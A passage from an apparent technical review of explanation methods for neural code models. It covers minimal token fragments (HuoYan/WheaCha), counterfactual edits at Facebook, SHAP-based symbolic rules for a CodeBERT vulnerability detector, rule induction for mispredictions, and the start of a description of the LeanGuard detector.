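Testing every combination of tokens would take far too long, so Wang and colleagues search first for statements and then for tokens within them. Their tool, HuoYan, splits the method into statements and tests each one for both properties. If none qualifies, it tests all pairs, then all sets of three, and so on. This could be very slow, but in over a million programs HuoYan never needed more than three statements. A method with 20 statements has 1,350 sets of up to three, few enough to test.

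In the example, the statement that adds the item is the only single statement with both properties. The fine search then tries to delete each leaf of that statement's syntax tree. If a deletion fails either test, HuoYan replaces the leaf with a name that the model has never seen. The prediction may depend on there being a name at that point, regardless of which name it is, and deletion alone would not reveal this.

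The tool must keep both `mItems` and `add`, because the model stops predicting `addItem` if either name is deleted or replaced. It can delete the argument `position` and the call `genItem()`, which leaves `mItems.add()`. The tool repeats the pass until nothing more changes.

This procedure guarantees that no further single step works, but a shorter fragment could still exist. Wang and colleagues checked for this by testing every shorter combination of tokens for 79,208 fragments, which took almost three months, and found none that qualified. They chose methods that were short or had short fragments, so the result is weaker evidence about long methods. The published breakdown covers code2vec, seq-GNN and two other models that predict names, but not GGNN or CodeBERT, which are also in the main experiments.

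#### Fragments from four models

GGNN is a graph network that finds misused variables in C#. The version of CodeBERT in these experiments writes descriptions of Java code. Code2vec and seq-GNN predicted names on three Java datasets of different sizes, so the table gives their results as ranges. The comparison is with a version of delta debugging that tests for both sufficiency and necessity.

| Model | Tokens, HuoYan | Tokens, delta debugging | Time, HuoYan | Fragments of names only |
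|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 8.5–9.9 | 14.2–17.1 | 14–20 s | 50–59% |
| seq-GNN | 5.7–6.8 | 10.0–14.8 | 10–12 s | 64–78% |
| GGNN | 6.8 | 14.2 | 8 s | 53% |
| CodeBERT | 6.8 | 13.6 | 11 s | 49% |

HuoYan's fragments are much shorter than delta debugging's, and delta debugging never found a shorter one. Delta debugging was faster in three of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Wang and colleagues write that no fragment has more than 15 tokens, but their statistics for the exhaustive check include a few with 16 or 17.

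In about half or more of the cases, every statement in the fragment has shrunk to a single identifier. For example, the model still predicts `sort` for a sorting method that has been reduced to the variable `swapped`. Seq-GNN and GGNN also receive information about how data moves between variables, but at most 2.7% of their fragments depend on it. These models were built to use program structure, but most of their predictions seem to come from names.

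The token counts seem to include more than names. A fragment made up only of names can contain at most three, since HuoYan never needed more than three statements. On the smallest Java dataset, 78% of seq-GNN's fragments contained only names, yet the average over all fragments was 6.7 tokens. If the name-only fragments had at most three tokens each, the others would average almost 20, which is above the reported maximum. The counts therefore probably include punctuation, and the number of meaningful tokens is smaller than the table's figures.

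### Redundant clues and predictions that change back

If either of two unsafe `strcpy` calls is enough for the model to predict "insecure", Sivand would keep only one, and which one would depend on the order in which it deletes code. WheaCha has to return both. If there were ten such calls, WheaCha would return all ten, so a long fragment may simply mean that the code contains plenty of simple evidence for the prediction.

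WheaCha would also return two parts if the model reacts only when an unsafe copy and a small buffer appear together. Removing either part would then change the verdict, whereas with the two `strcpy` calls a developer would have to remove both. The fragment alone does not show whether either part is enough or both are needed. Testing each part separately on the model would show this, and takes two more predictions.

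These examples rely on the assumption that a sufficient fragment remains sufficient when more code surrounds it, which is false for the `addItem` method. The model predicts `addItem` from the log statement alone, but it predicts `retQueue` from the method without `mItems.add()`, which still contains the log statement. The log message does push the prediction toward `addItem`, but the rest of the code evidently pushes it more strongly toward `retQueue`.

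Delta debugging depends on a similar assumption, called monotony, that if a fragment meets the requirements, so does every larger fragment that contains it. Wang and colleagues show how the search fails when this assumption doesn't hold. Delta debugging reduces the `addItem` method to five names, `size`, `return`, `mItems`, `add` and `position`, and stops there because deleting any one of them changes the prediction. It never tries deleting `size`, `return` and `position` together, which would leave `mItems.add()`, a smaller fragment that meets the requirements.

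The scores for the shortened Android method show the same thing. The probability of `onCreate` fell from 1.0 to 0.46 as Sivand deleted characters, then rose to 0.86 after further deletions. If the prediction had changed at the low point, the search would have rejected that deletion and might have ended with a longer program. HuoYan is less prone to this because it starts from small sets of statements, but its fine search can still get stuck.

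### A check with retrained models

Fragments such as `mItems.add()` are very different from the complete methods the models were trained on, so predictions from them may be unreliable. Wang and colleagues respond by retraining, as Vafa and colleagues do, but they retrain only to check the explanations of the original model.

They applied their search to the training programs and collected the kinds of fragments it produces. Then 458 students and 84 professional developers judged whether each fragment fitted its source program's label. Two people judged each fragment, and both had to agree. Rejected fragments received a new label that did not occur in the original data. This added about 337,000 training programs to the smallest Java dataset.

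A fragment is less likely to result from unfamiliar inputs if the original and retrained models both depend on it. HuoYan found exactly the same fragment before and after retraining for 92.5 to 97.3% of the test programs, depending on the model and dataset. Sivand did so for only 38 to 46%.

The agreement for HuoYan is strong evidence that its fragments are not merely artifacts of unfamiliar inputs. The low figure for Sivand is weaker evidence that its fragments are artifacts. A program often has several sufficient fragments, and a small change in the model can lead Sivand to a different one even if both models handle fragments well. The added training data also came from HuoYan's search, so it probably resembled HuoYan's test inputs more closely than Sivand's. People approved fragments that seemed to fit their labels, so the retraining may also have taught the model to rely on the kind of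 fragment that HuoYan finds.

### Agreement with Integrated Gradients, SHAP and attention

Wang and colleagues also checked whether methods that rank tokens put the wheat at the top. One of these methods, Integrated Gradients, adds up the model's gradients as the input changes from a blank starting point to its actual values. The table shows how often the whole fragment was among the highest-ranked tokens, with the range across the four models.

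| Ranking | In the top 10% | In the top 50% | In the top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 2–8% | 9–14% | 23–30% |
| SHAP | 4–6% | 6–16% | 55–74% |
| Attention | 38–53% | 51–63% | 60–69% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that none of these methods finds the wheat reliably. That is true, but it counts against the other methods only if one accepts WheaCha's definition of the right answer. SHAP values aren't calculated to find the shortest fragment that is both sufficient and necessary. The log statement in `addItem` could deserve a high SHAP value because it is sufficient by itself, but Wang and colleagues would count that as an error.

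The standard is also strict, since missing one token of a fragment counts the same as missing all of them. A random ranking would place all of an eight-token fragment in its top 90% about 43% of the time. Integrated Gradients does so less often, which suggests it consistently ranks some part of the fragment near the bottom. If the fragments include punctuation, a ranking could place every important name near the top and still fail because it placed a bracket too low.

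For the `addItem` prediction, Wang and colleagues say that none of the five tokens ranked highest by Integrated Gradients belongs to the wheat. But the name `mItems` appears in both, so the top five must include a different occurrence of it in the method. For a model that relies mainly on names, ranking that token highly is arguably close to correct.

The relatively good result for attention is surprising given the doubts described earlier. It shows that, at least for these models, the tokens that get the most attention often include the ones that decide a prediction. But ranking tokens by attention does not show where the fragment ends.

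### Counterfactual edits

A developer who learns that a model's prediction depends on a certain call may still not know what to write instead. A counterfactual edit offers a concrete alternative by replacing a few tokens so that the prediction changes. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, Cito, Dillig and colleagues (2021) developed the method at Facebook for models that review code changes before deployment.

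In one example, a change replaces the function `genStoreHandle` with the slower `genHandle`, and a model predicts that the program will slow down. If `genSimple` is used instead of `genHandle`, the model no longer predicts a slowdown. The developer can therefore check that call before the rest of the change.

Cito and colleagues require such an edit to change both the model's prediction and the correct answer, and to produce code that a programmer might have written. Requiring the correct answer to change separates these edits from adversarial examples, which change the prediction but not the correct answer. For example, if renaming a local variable removed a warning about speed, the edit would reveal a weakness in the model rather than a cause of the slowdown.

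No algorithm can check this condition, because the correct answer is unknown when the model makes its prediction. Cito and colleagues assume that a reasonably accurate model will usually change its prediction for natural code only when the correct answer changes too. They also infer that the original prediction was probably wrong if an edit changes it but a developer sees no reason for that edit to change the answer.

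#### Finding natural replacements

To propose an edit, the method hides a token and has a masked language model fill the gap. The model uses the code on both sides of the gap, so it tends to suggest names that fit. Deleting the token or replacing it with something arbitrary could change the prediction merely because the result looks strange. In an example from Cito and colleagues, replacing a return value with `await 5` removes the warning about speed, but the resulting explanation points to a line that has nothing to do with it.

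The search starts with single tokens. It tests each suggested replacement, and if none changes the prediction, it adds another token to the most promising candidate and tries again. It changes every occurrence of an identifier together, because developers in early interviews found it confusing when a class was renamed in one place but not elsewhere. They also disliked edits spread far apart, so the search favors changes that are close together.

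An edit removes one clue and adds another, so the warning may disappear because `genHandle` had raised the score or because the model associates `genSimple` with fast code. Trying several natural replacements would help to distinguish these explanations. If most replacements remove the warning, `genHandle` is the likelier cause. The search already tests several suggestions, so this would add little work.

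As described, the method also only replaces existing tokens. This works well when the problem is a badly chosen function, but many repairs require extra code. In the `set_name` function from the beginning, a safe copy requires the size of `dst`, which means adding an argument or a check. Replacing only `strcpy` might stop the model from predicting "insecure" without fixing the code.

#### Results at Facebook

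The three models all resemble BERT, a network pretrained to fill gaps in text, and Facebook pretrained them on millions of code changes. One predicts whether a change will slow the program down, and another predicts whether the change's test plan should include a screenshot. The third flags changes that may let untrusted data spread through a program.

Three engineers and researchers at Facebook judged 30 predictions, each shown with an explanation. They found the explanation useful in 25 cases and correctly decided whether the model was right in 26. When an explanation highlighted an irrelevant part of the code or included an absurd replacement, they took it as a sign that the prediction was wrong. When it matched what they expected, they tended to trust the prediction, which one said could be confirmation bias.

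The results are encouraging but hard to interpret because nobody judged the same predictions without explanations. Some of the 26 correct decisions may therefore come from the participants' knowledge of the code. The share of predictions that were correct is also unknown, and if it was high, someone who always trusted the model would have done well too.

The published breakdown gives percentages for only two of the models. Those percentages fit 20 predictions about speed (17 decided correctly) and 10 about screenshots (9 decided correctly). That accounts for all 30 predictions, so the test probably didn't include the model for untrusted data.

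In a separate test, Cito and colleagues compared the edits found for that model with explanations by experts. They drew 30 code changes at random and kept only the 11 for which the search found an edit of at most five tokens. In 10 of these, at least one of the top five edits overlapped by half or more with the code the experts had mentioned. Two of the authors judged the overlap. The result excludes the other 19 changes, for which a developer would presumably have received no usable explanation.

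They also compared their edits with a greedy method that deletes tokens until the prediction changes. The deletion method found nothing for four of the 11 changes. Their edits were as good or better in 10 cases, judged first by whether they matched the experts' reasons and then by length. This supports replacing tokens rather than deleting them, although the sample is small and agreement with experts measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

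Generating the edits took about 30 seconds for a small change and 10 minutes for a very large one. That is acceptable for code review, where the computation can run in the background, but too slow for a developer who wants to try alternatives while writing code.

### Larger models and more recent work

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, and most were trained for a single task. Rabin and colleagues suspected that single-task training encourages shortcuts and suggested that training on many tasks might lead models to use more of a program. Today's large code models are trained on many tasks, so the early results may not apply to them.

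Two recent results described earlier fit the finding that models rely heavily on names. Identifiers tended to remain when Alfageeh and colleagues shortened prompts, and FeatureSHAP attributed much of a method's summary to the method's declaration. Neither result measures how much of an ordinary program a large model could do without, so the early figures of 60 to 90% remain untested on large models.

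*Success is in the Details* (2025) uses counterfactuals to evaluate and improve how sensitive large code models are to details. In the early finding, a small model named a sorting method from the variable `swapped` alone. Such a model may give the same name to a method that sorts incorrectly, and a counterfactual test could show whether a larger model distinguishes the two. A model can fail this test even if every explanation of its predictions is accurate.

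Language models can also produce the edits. In *iFlip* (2026), a model revises an edit over several rounds, using feedback on the classifier's confidence, the words that most influenced the classifier, and the edit itself, described in plain language. On ordinary text, this balanced changing the prediction against keeping the edit small better than three earlier methods did. Pointing to influential words and stopping early were both important. Such a model could insert a missing length check, which swapping tokens one for one cannot do. It could also rewrite more than necessary, and for code someone would still have to check that the edited program compiles and that the correct answer has changed.

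## Turning SHAP values into symbolic rules

Fragments and edits explain one prediction at a time. In February 2025, Velasco and colleagues proposed a way to condense local explanations of a vulnerability detector into a few symbolic rules. They compute SHAP values for the tokens of several hundred functions, look for patterns in where tokens of a given type appear, and write the patterns as if-then statements. They call this Neurosymbolic Program Comprehension because they ultimately want to combine a neural network with explicit rules instead of making the network larger.

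### From SHAP values to a rule

The procedure has six steps:

1. Compute a SHAP value for every token of each function.
2. Tag each token with a syntax type, such as literal, operator or comment, from the function's syntax tree.
3. Pool the tokens of secure and insecure functions, then sort them by type and position. All literals in positions 0 to 50, for example, form one cell.
4. In each cell, fit a simple classifier that predicts whether a token comes from a secure or an insecure function.
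5. Keep the cell if the classifier is right more than 60% of the time and its decision boundary crosses the x-axis.
6. Write the result as a rule about that type of token in those positions.

Velasco and colleagues use logistic regression in step 4 but do not write out the equation. They describe curves that relate SHAP values to positions, which fits a regression with two inputs, the position $i$ and the SHAP value $\varphi$:

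$$P(\text{insecure})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1 i+b_2\varphi)}}.$$

The decision boundary is the line on which this probability is 0.5. It crosses the x-axis ($\varphi=0$) at position $-b_0/b_1$. With the invented coefficients $b_0=2.15$, $b_1=-0.05$ and $b_2=20$, it crosses at position 43. A literal with a SHAP value of zero gets a probability of 0.76 at position 20 and 0.48 at position 45, so the regression predicts "insecure" for the first and "secure" for the second.

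Every published crossing lies inside its own position range, so a missing value presumably means that the line crosses outside it. If so, step 5 selects cells where the predicted class changes partway through the range, and it can discard a strong pattern that holds throughout. For example, comments in positions 251 to 300 had the second-highest accuracy of all cells, 0.69, but produced no rule because they had no crossing.

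### The case study and its two example rules

Velasco and colleagues applied the procedure to a version of CodeBERT that another developer had fine-tuned to detect insecure code. They took 300 insecure and 300 secure functions, none longer than 500 tokens, from the validation split of the model's dataset. They divided the first 300 positions into six ranges and distinguished eight syntax types, which gives 48 cells, 40 of which have results. The table shows the cells that matter most for the rules ("primitive" refers to built-in types such as `int`).

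| Syntax type | Positions | Accuracy | Crossing at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0–50 | 0.74 | 38 |
| Type | 251–300 | 0.67 | 299 |
| Punctuation | 0–50 | 0.61 | 45 |
| Literal | 0–50 | 0.60 | 43 |
| Operator | 251–300 | 0.59 | 280 |
| Primitive | 51–100 | 0.57 | 77 |
| Primitive | 0–50 | 0.50 | 20 |
| Primitive | 101–150 | 0.33 | 139 |

One example rule is that if a function contains a literal in positions 0 to 43, the model will probably classify it as insecure. Another is that if a function contains an operator in positions 251 to 280, the model will probably classify it as secure.

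The second rule does not meet the paper's standard, because the accuracy in its cell is 0.59. The first rule barely meets it, and only if the unrounded accuracy is slightly above 0.60. Velasco and colleagues also list primitives among the types that passed both conditions, although no primitive cell reached an accuracy of 0.60. Four cells pass, counting the literal cell. Neither example rule comes from the strongest of these, operators in positions 0 to 50.

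They attribute the two rules to programming habits. Early literals often come from hardcoded values and initialization, which they consider common in insecure code, while late operators tend to belong to logical constructs in well-structured code. These explanations are plausible but untested, and the opposite result would be just as easy to explain. For example, late operators might belong to pointer arithmetic in long functions, where a buffer overflow is easy to miss.

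### How many cells would pass by chance

An accuracy of 0.60 is hard to judge without knowing what a regression would achieve on meaningless data. The 600 functions are evenly split between the two classes, but the tokens in a cell may not be. If 60% of the literals in a range came from insecure functions, always predicting "insecure" would reach 0.60. Velasco and colleagues do not report the number of tokens in each cell or the share from each class, and they describe no test on functions that were not used to fit the regressions.

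The number of tokens also matters because the search covered 40 cells. Suppose the regressions did no better than chance on two equally common classes. With 30 test tokens in a cell, a regression would get at least 18 right about 18% of the time, so about seven of the 40 cells would reach 0.60 accuracy by luck. With 100 tokens per cell, about one would. With thousands of independent tokens, this would almost never happen, but tokens from the same function are not independent because they share a label.

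Some cells probably contain very few tokens. An accuracy of 0.33, which appears once for primitives and once for types, is strange in a two-class problem because reversing every prediction would raise it to 0.67. Three or six tokens could produce either value, though larger numbers could too.

The crossings don't help separate real patterns from luck either. A crossing appears in 4 of the 11 cells with an accuracy of at least 0.60 and in 11 of the 29 others, almost the same proportion.

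Velasco and colleagues modeled step 4 on probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read some property from a network's internal values. In probing, the standard remedy for this problem is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), cited in the proposal. A control task gives the probe random labels, so the probe can succeed only by learning arbitrary patterns itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If the literal cell reached 0.58 with random labels, for instance, its selectivity would be only 0.02.

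Position needs a separate control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether inserting one of a model's internal states will lead to a successful answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognizing position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

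For the rules about code, a similar control would shuffle the labels among whole functions of similar length, refit all 40 regressions and count how many cells pass. Repeating this a thousand times would show whether four passing cells is unusual. The repeats would take little compute because they reuse the SHAP values, which take the most compute to produce. At the earlier estimate of roughly 3,000 model calls for an input of 500 tokens, computing SHAP values for 600 functions of that length would take 1.8 million calls.

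### Dataset labels in place of the model's verdicts

Both example rules predict how the model will classify a function, and Velasco and colleagues describe the method as starting from functions that the model predicts to be secure or insecure. In the case study, however, they divided the functions by their label in the dataset, and they do not mention removing those that the model misclassified.

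That would matter little if the model were accurate. The developer reports 65.3% accuracy on the test set in the Hugging Face model card, *CodeBERT fine-tuned for Insecure Code Detection*, compared with 62.1% for the ordinary CodeBERT baseline. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) reports that 54% of the functions in this dataset are non-vulnerable, so always answering "secure" would be right more than half the time. If the model were equally accurate on the 600 functions, its prediction would contradict the label for about 200 of them.

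A regression could therefore describe the dataset better than it describes the model. Suppose the regression predicts the label correctly 60% of the time, the model does so 65% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They would then agree in $0.60\times0.65+0.40\times0.35=0.53$ of cases. A claim about the model requires the real agreement rate, which nobody has reported. It may well be higher than this, since the SHAP values come from the model's own scores.

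### C functions described as Java

Velasco and colleagues say they studied Java code, but the dataset they name, Devign, contains C code. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021), whose *CodeXGLUE* benchmark includes Devign, say it has 27,318 manually labeled functions from two C projects, the machine emulator QEMU and the media software FFmpeg. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) also describes the benchmark's version as C functions.

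"Java" may be only a slip in the text, which would not affect the results, but if a Java parser supplied the syntax types, many of the tags may be wrong. One of the eight types is "access modifiers", such as `public` and `private` in Java. C has no access modifiers, but many C functions begin with `static`, which a Java parser would group with them. That would explain why this type has a result only for positions 0 to 50. It might also explain the odd accuracies for types and primitives, because a Java parser would fail on much of the code. The published description is too short to show whether a Java parser was used.

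Lu and colleagues shuffled all functions at random before dividing them into training, validation and test sets, so functions from both FFmpeg and QEMU appear in all three. If one project has more vulnerable functions in the dataset and its programmers also tend to initialize variables at the top of a function, early literals would correlate with the insecure label even if they had nothing to do with security. Fitting the regressions on QEMU and testing them on FFmpeg would be a simple way to check for this.

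### Rules with only presence and position

Velasco and colleagues say that conditions should refer to both a feature's presence and its SHAP value, but their example rules include only presence and position. With the two-input regression above, such a rule gives the prediction for a token whose SHAP value is exactly zero, meaning that it contributes nothing to the score. For a literal at position 20, that probability was 0.76. With a SHAP value of −0.1, the probability falls to 0.30 and the regression predicts "secure", while the rule still gives "insecure".

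A rule is much easier to use without the SHAP value. A rule that includes it can be applied only after thousands of model calls, when the developer already has the model's prediction. But the shorter rule is a different classifier from the one whose accuracy is given in the table, so it needs to be tested separately.

They also suggest that a type of token with consistently high SHAP values at the start of insecure code may be a necessary condition for the verdict "insecure". A high SHAP value doesn't show that a token is necessary. In the invented scores for `set_name`, the literal had a Shapley value of 0.20, but the verdict stayed the same without it. The example rule about literals doesn't express a necessary condition either, because it doesn't cover functions without an early literal.

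The rules' reliance on token positions causes further problems. Only a function with more than 250 tokens can have an operator in positions 251 to 280, and a function that long will usually have one, so the second rule may mean little more than "long functions are secure". The first rule depends on how the tokenizer divides names. If a literal is at position 42 and a programmer renames two parameters so that each takes one more token, the literal moves to position 44 and the rule no longer applies. The program still works the same way, and the model's prediction probably wouldn't change exactly where the rule stops applying.

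The two rules can also contradict each other. A function with a literal at position 10 and an operator at position 260 meets both conditions, and the proposal has no priority order or weights for deciding between them.

### A worked example of coverage and fidelity

The first rule may apply to a large majority of functions, since many begin by setting a variable to some value. An example with invented numbers shows how useful the rule would be in that case. A model classifies 600 functions, 570 of which have a literal in positions 0 to 43.

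| | Verdict "insecure" | Verdict "secure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early literal | 290 | 280 | 570 |
| No early literal | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| All functions | 300 | 300 | 600 |

The rule's coverage is $570/600=95\%$, and its fidelity is $290/570=50.9\%$. Always guessing "insecure" would match the model 50% of the time, so knowing about the early literal improves agreement by less than one percentage point.

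The same functions can still produce a cell that passes the 60% threshold, because the regression counts tokens while the rule counts functions. Suppose each of the 290 insecure functions has three early literals and each of the 280 secure ones has two. There are then 870 early literals from insecure functions and 560 from secure ones, so predicting "insecure" for every literal is right in $870/1430=60.8\%$ of cases. The model's prediction does correlate with the number of early literals here, but a rule based only on whether a function has any loses this information. A rule that required at least three would separate the two groups perfectly.

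Measures of fidelity differ in how easily they expose such a rule. *MAnchors* (2025) and *Beyond Attribution* (2024) call the 50.9% precision. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) counts agreement over all inputs, so the functions that the rule does not cover also need a verdict. If that verdict is "secure", the agreement is $(290+20)/600=51.7\%$. When one predicted class is much more common than the other, the same work suggests an F-score, which combines precision with recall, the share of insecure verdicts that the rule catches. Here the recall is $290/300=96.7\%$ and the F-score is 0.67, which is higher than the precision and the agreement but no better than the F-score from always guessing "insecure".

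The fidelity of such a broad rule also depends on the share of functions the model labels "insecure". If that share were 40% instead of 50%, with early literals as common in each group as before, fidelity would drop to 41%. This matters for the case study because Velasco and colleagues chose equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions from a dataset in which 45.6% are vulnerable, according to *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*.

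A narrow rule can be far more informative. If 40 of the 600 functions call `strcpy` and the model labels 36 of those insecure, the rule "a call to `strcpy` means insecure" covers only 6.7% of the functions but has 90% fidelity. The Anchors method, which *MAnchors* speeds up, favors such rules because it first requires a rule to reach a chosen precision with high probability and only then searches for the widest coverage. The early-literal rule in this example would fail the precision requirement at any threshold well above 50%.

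### What the rules are for

In their review of symbolic explanations for deep learning, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano distinguish between extracting symbolic knowledge from a network, injecting it into one, and building hybrid systems that have both neural and symbolic parts from the start. Velasco and colleagues present their work as the first documented attempt to embed a symbolic layer in a large code model, but their experiment covers only extraction, and the rules never influence the model.

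The proposed next step is injection, where the rules could guide further fine-tuning or help with distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Velasco and colleagues also want a second set of rules for patterns that go with unreliable predictions, though they give no example of one. A system could use these rules to adjust the model's answer when the model's confidence is low.

Fine-tuning a model on extracted rules risks teaching it another model's flaws. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found that detectors trained without explicit reasoning tend to rely on surface patterns and raise false alarms on code that programmers have already repaired. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a false-alarm rate of 94%, which fell to 65% when its fine-tuning included explicit reasoning. A shallow rule may therefore describe a detector quite accurately, and a model trained on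 that rule would learn to rely on the same surface patterns.

Using rules for uncertain cases, such as a function the model scores at 0.52, seems more promising, although a rule that merely imitates the model can't correct it. The choice to divide the functions by their dataset labels may help. It makes the rules weaker explanations of the model, but they might capture something about vulnerable code that the model misses. One could test this by comparing the model's accuracy with and without the rules on test-set functions with scores near 0.5.

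Velasco and colleagues computed SHAP values for only one model, and they say the evidence is not sufficient to extend the rules to other models, tasks or datasets. They plan a more rigorous mathematical foundation and want people to check whether the rules are correct, understandable and useful. Human judges could reject an absurd rule, but a rule that makes sense to a programmer may still be wrong about the model. They presented the paper in April 2025 at the International Conference on Program Comprehension (ICPC), in a track for early research. According to ICPC's *Call for Papers*, submissions to this track "do not require a solid evaluation", so it would be unfair to criticize the missing tests as one would in a finished study.

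*A Path Less Traveled* (Mastropaolo and Poshyvanyk, 2025), by two of the same researchers, soon extended the idea to software engineering as a whole. It adds a third component, chaos, meaning small, controlled disturbances of the inputs or of the conditions under which a program runs. Mastropaolo and Poshyvanyk hope that these disturbances will expose hidden weaknesses and prepare models for unfamiliar data. The position paper contains no new evidence about the rules, but it names practical obstacles, including the labor of writing rules by hand and keeping them up to date. Automatically extracted rules would reduce that labor if they were good enough. Mastropaolo and Poshyvanyk also expect symbolic methods, with the help of formal verification, to guarantee that generated code meets defined standards. Rules written as a specification could conceivably support such a guarantee, but a rule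 fitted to SHAP values with an accuracy of about 60% cannot.

No one seems to have since published a test of the two example rules. Mastropaolo and Poshyvanyk later worked with Vitale and colleagues on FeatureSHAP, which produces scores instead of rules. A basic test of the literal rule would not need SHAP. The classifier and dataset are public, so anyone could run the model once on each of the 2,732 test functions and count how often it labels functions with an early literal "insecure".

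## Rules fitted to outputs, rules that decide, and rules a model states

Testing whether a detector tends to label functions "insecure" when a literal appears early in them requires only the detector's inputs and outputs. A rule learner automates this kind of test by trying many conditions and keeping those that fit best. The resulting rules summarize how the model's outputs relate to its inputs. In a hybrid detector, by contrast, a logical check helps produce the verdict, so changing a rule can change the answer. A language model can also name a rule or a line of code when asked why it gave an answer, but this explanation is itself model output and may or may not be true.

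### Learning rules from a model's answers

*RuleMatrix* (2018) uses the term model induction for the general approach of training a surrogate, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, to predict a trained model's outputs. This works for any classifier because it doesn't require access to the classifier's internals.

The learner's prediction target determines what its rules describe. If it predicts the model's verdicts, its rules describe when the model answers "insecure". In *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models using Rule Induction*, Cito, Dillig and colleagues (2021) had the learner predict whether each of the model's predictions was right or wrong, so its rules describe where the model makes mistakes. Buchwinkler, in *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models with Influential Input Features*, points out that most well-known explanation methods don't use the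 correct answers.

The method builds simple conditions from a feature, a comparison and a value, such as "more than two files removed". A beam search then combines these conditions into rules, extending only the most promising candidates at each step and balancing precision, recall and length. Precision here is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong predictions that the rules flag.

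*Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions* (Eberlein, Cito and Grunske, 2025) replaced this search with decision trees. A tree repeatedly splits the data into groups to separate right predictions from wrong ones. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals $2p(1-p)$ when a share $p$ of the group's predictions is wrong.

Suppose a detector is wrong about 20 of 100 functions, which gives an impurity of 0.32. The numbers in this example are invented.

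| Condition | Functions that meet it | Wrong predictions among them | Average impurity after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 lines | 50 | 14 | 0.307 |
| Calls `memcpy` | 25 | 15 | 0.213 |

The tree splits on `memcpy` because this lowers the impurity more. Suppose 16 of the 25 functions that call `memcpy` do not contain `sizeof`, and the detector is wrong about 14 of those 16. The tree then yields the rule "if a function calls `memcpy` and does not contain `sizeof`, the prediction is probably wrong", with a precision of $14/16=87.5\%$ and a recall of $14/20=70\%$. MMDFast, the tool by Eberlein and colleagues, stops by default when its rules cover 60% of the errors, so it would stop here. Otherwise it would train another tree on the functions that the rule does not cover and join the new rule to the old one with "or".

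#### Errors in predicting merge conflicts

Eberlein and colleagues demonstrate both methods on a model that predicts merge conflicts in Python projects. The data cover about 50,000 commits with 28 features each, including the number of files removed and the number of active developers. Good models reach about 95% accuracy on these data.

| Method | Rule for likely errors | Precision | Recall | Time |
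|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | Files changed in parallel > 0 and files removed > 2 | 0.186 | 0.443 | 37 minutes |
| Decision trees | (Files changed in parallel > 0 and commits > 1) or lines added > 23 | 0.344 | 0.617 | under 2 seconds |

If the model is wrong about 5% of the commits, it makes 2,500 errors. The beam-search rule flags about 6,000 commits and catches 1,100 of the errors. The model classified more than 80% of the flagged commits correctly, but a flagged commit is still almost four times as likely as a random one to involve an error. The decision-tree rule flags about 4,500 commits and catches 1,500 errors.

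MMDFast is fast mainly because it first ranks the features by how well they predict errors and keeps only the top three. In this example, the third, lines added, scored 0.066, and the fourth, duration, scored 0.061. A slightly different sample could have reversed their order and led to a different rule. Buchwinkler tested the two changes separately on 11 data sets and found that decision trees slightly improved the rules, while keeping only the top features made them slightly worse but much faster to produce. *Leveraging Feature Bias for Scalable Misprediction Explanation of Machine Learning Models* (2023) reports another method that reduced the time by 92%. It also retrains the model with more weight on the kinds of input it tends to get wrong.

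#### What error rules can establish

Cito and colleagues tried their method on models that Facebook used for software engineering. Eberlein and colleagues retell two of the cases. In one, the rules showed that Bug2Commit, which looks for the commit that caused a bug, often failed on long crash traces from iOS. Engineers added features to the model, and it made fewer errors. In the other, the rules pointed to an outdated feature that added noise to the rankings of a model called Oncall Recommendation.

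The drop in Bug2Commit's errors is better evidence than the rule alone, because the engineers changed something and observed the result. A rule with high precision on new data gives a developer reason to distrust the predictions it flags, but doesn't establish why they are wrong. In the invented example, the detector may never have used `sizeof`. As with early literals, the absence of `sizeof` might only mark functions from one project. An error is also only a disagreement with the dataset's label, so if many of that project's labels are wrong, the rule describes mistakes in the labels rather than in the detector.

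The merge-conflict model receives its 28 features as input, so a rule about removed files at least refers to something the model can use directly. A neural code model that reads tokens has no input for "number of lines", so someone has to choose which properties the rules may use. A rule about length could predict the model's errors well even if the model computes nothing that corresponds to length. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that classifiers with similar accuracy on the same data can differ considerably in which features matter to them.

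### A detector with a proof checker

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection*, present LeanGuard, which looks for five kinds of memory error in C and C++. One is use-after-free, in which a program uses an object after releasing its memory. They argue that language models are too quick to accept a fluent argument that code is safe. In LeanGuard, every dangerous operation instead needs a protection, such as a check that a pointer is valid. Lean 4, a proof assistant that accepts a statement only with a valid formal proof, checks whether there is one. An operation $o$ counts as safe under this condition:

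$$\text{discharged}(o)\iff\exists\,p\in P_o:\;p\prec_{\text{safe}}o .$$

$P_o$ is the set of protections of a suitable type for the same object, and $p\prec_{\text{safe}}o$ means that $p$ covers the operation. For example, a check inside one branch of an `if` statement does not cover an operation in the other branch.

LeanGuard reaches a verdict in six steps:

1. A parser lists candidate facts, such as checks, releases and uses of pointers. Lists of known risky patterns mark some of them as high-confidence.
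2. A language model reads the code and the candidates. It gives a verdict with a short reason, and proposes facts to add or remove.
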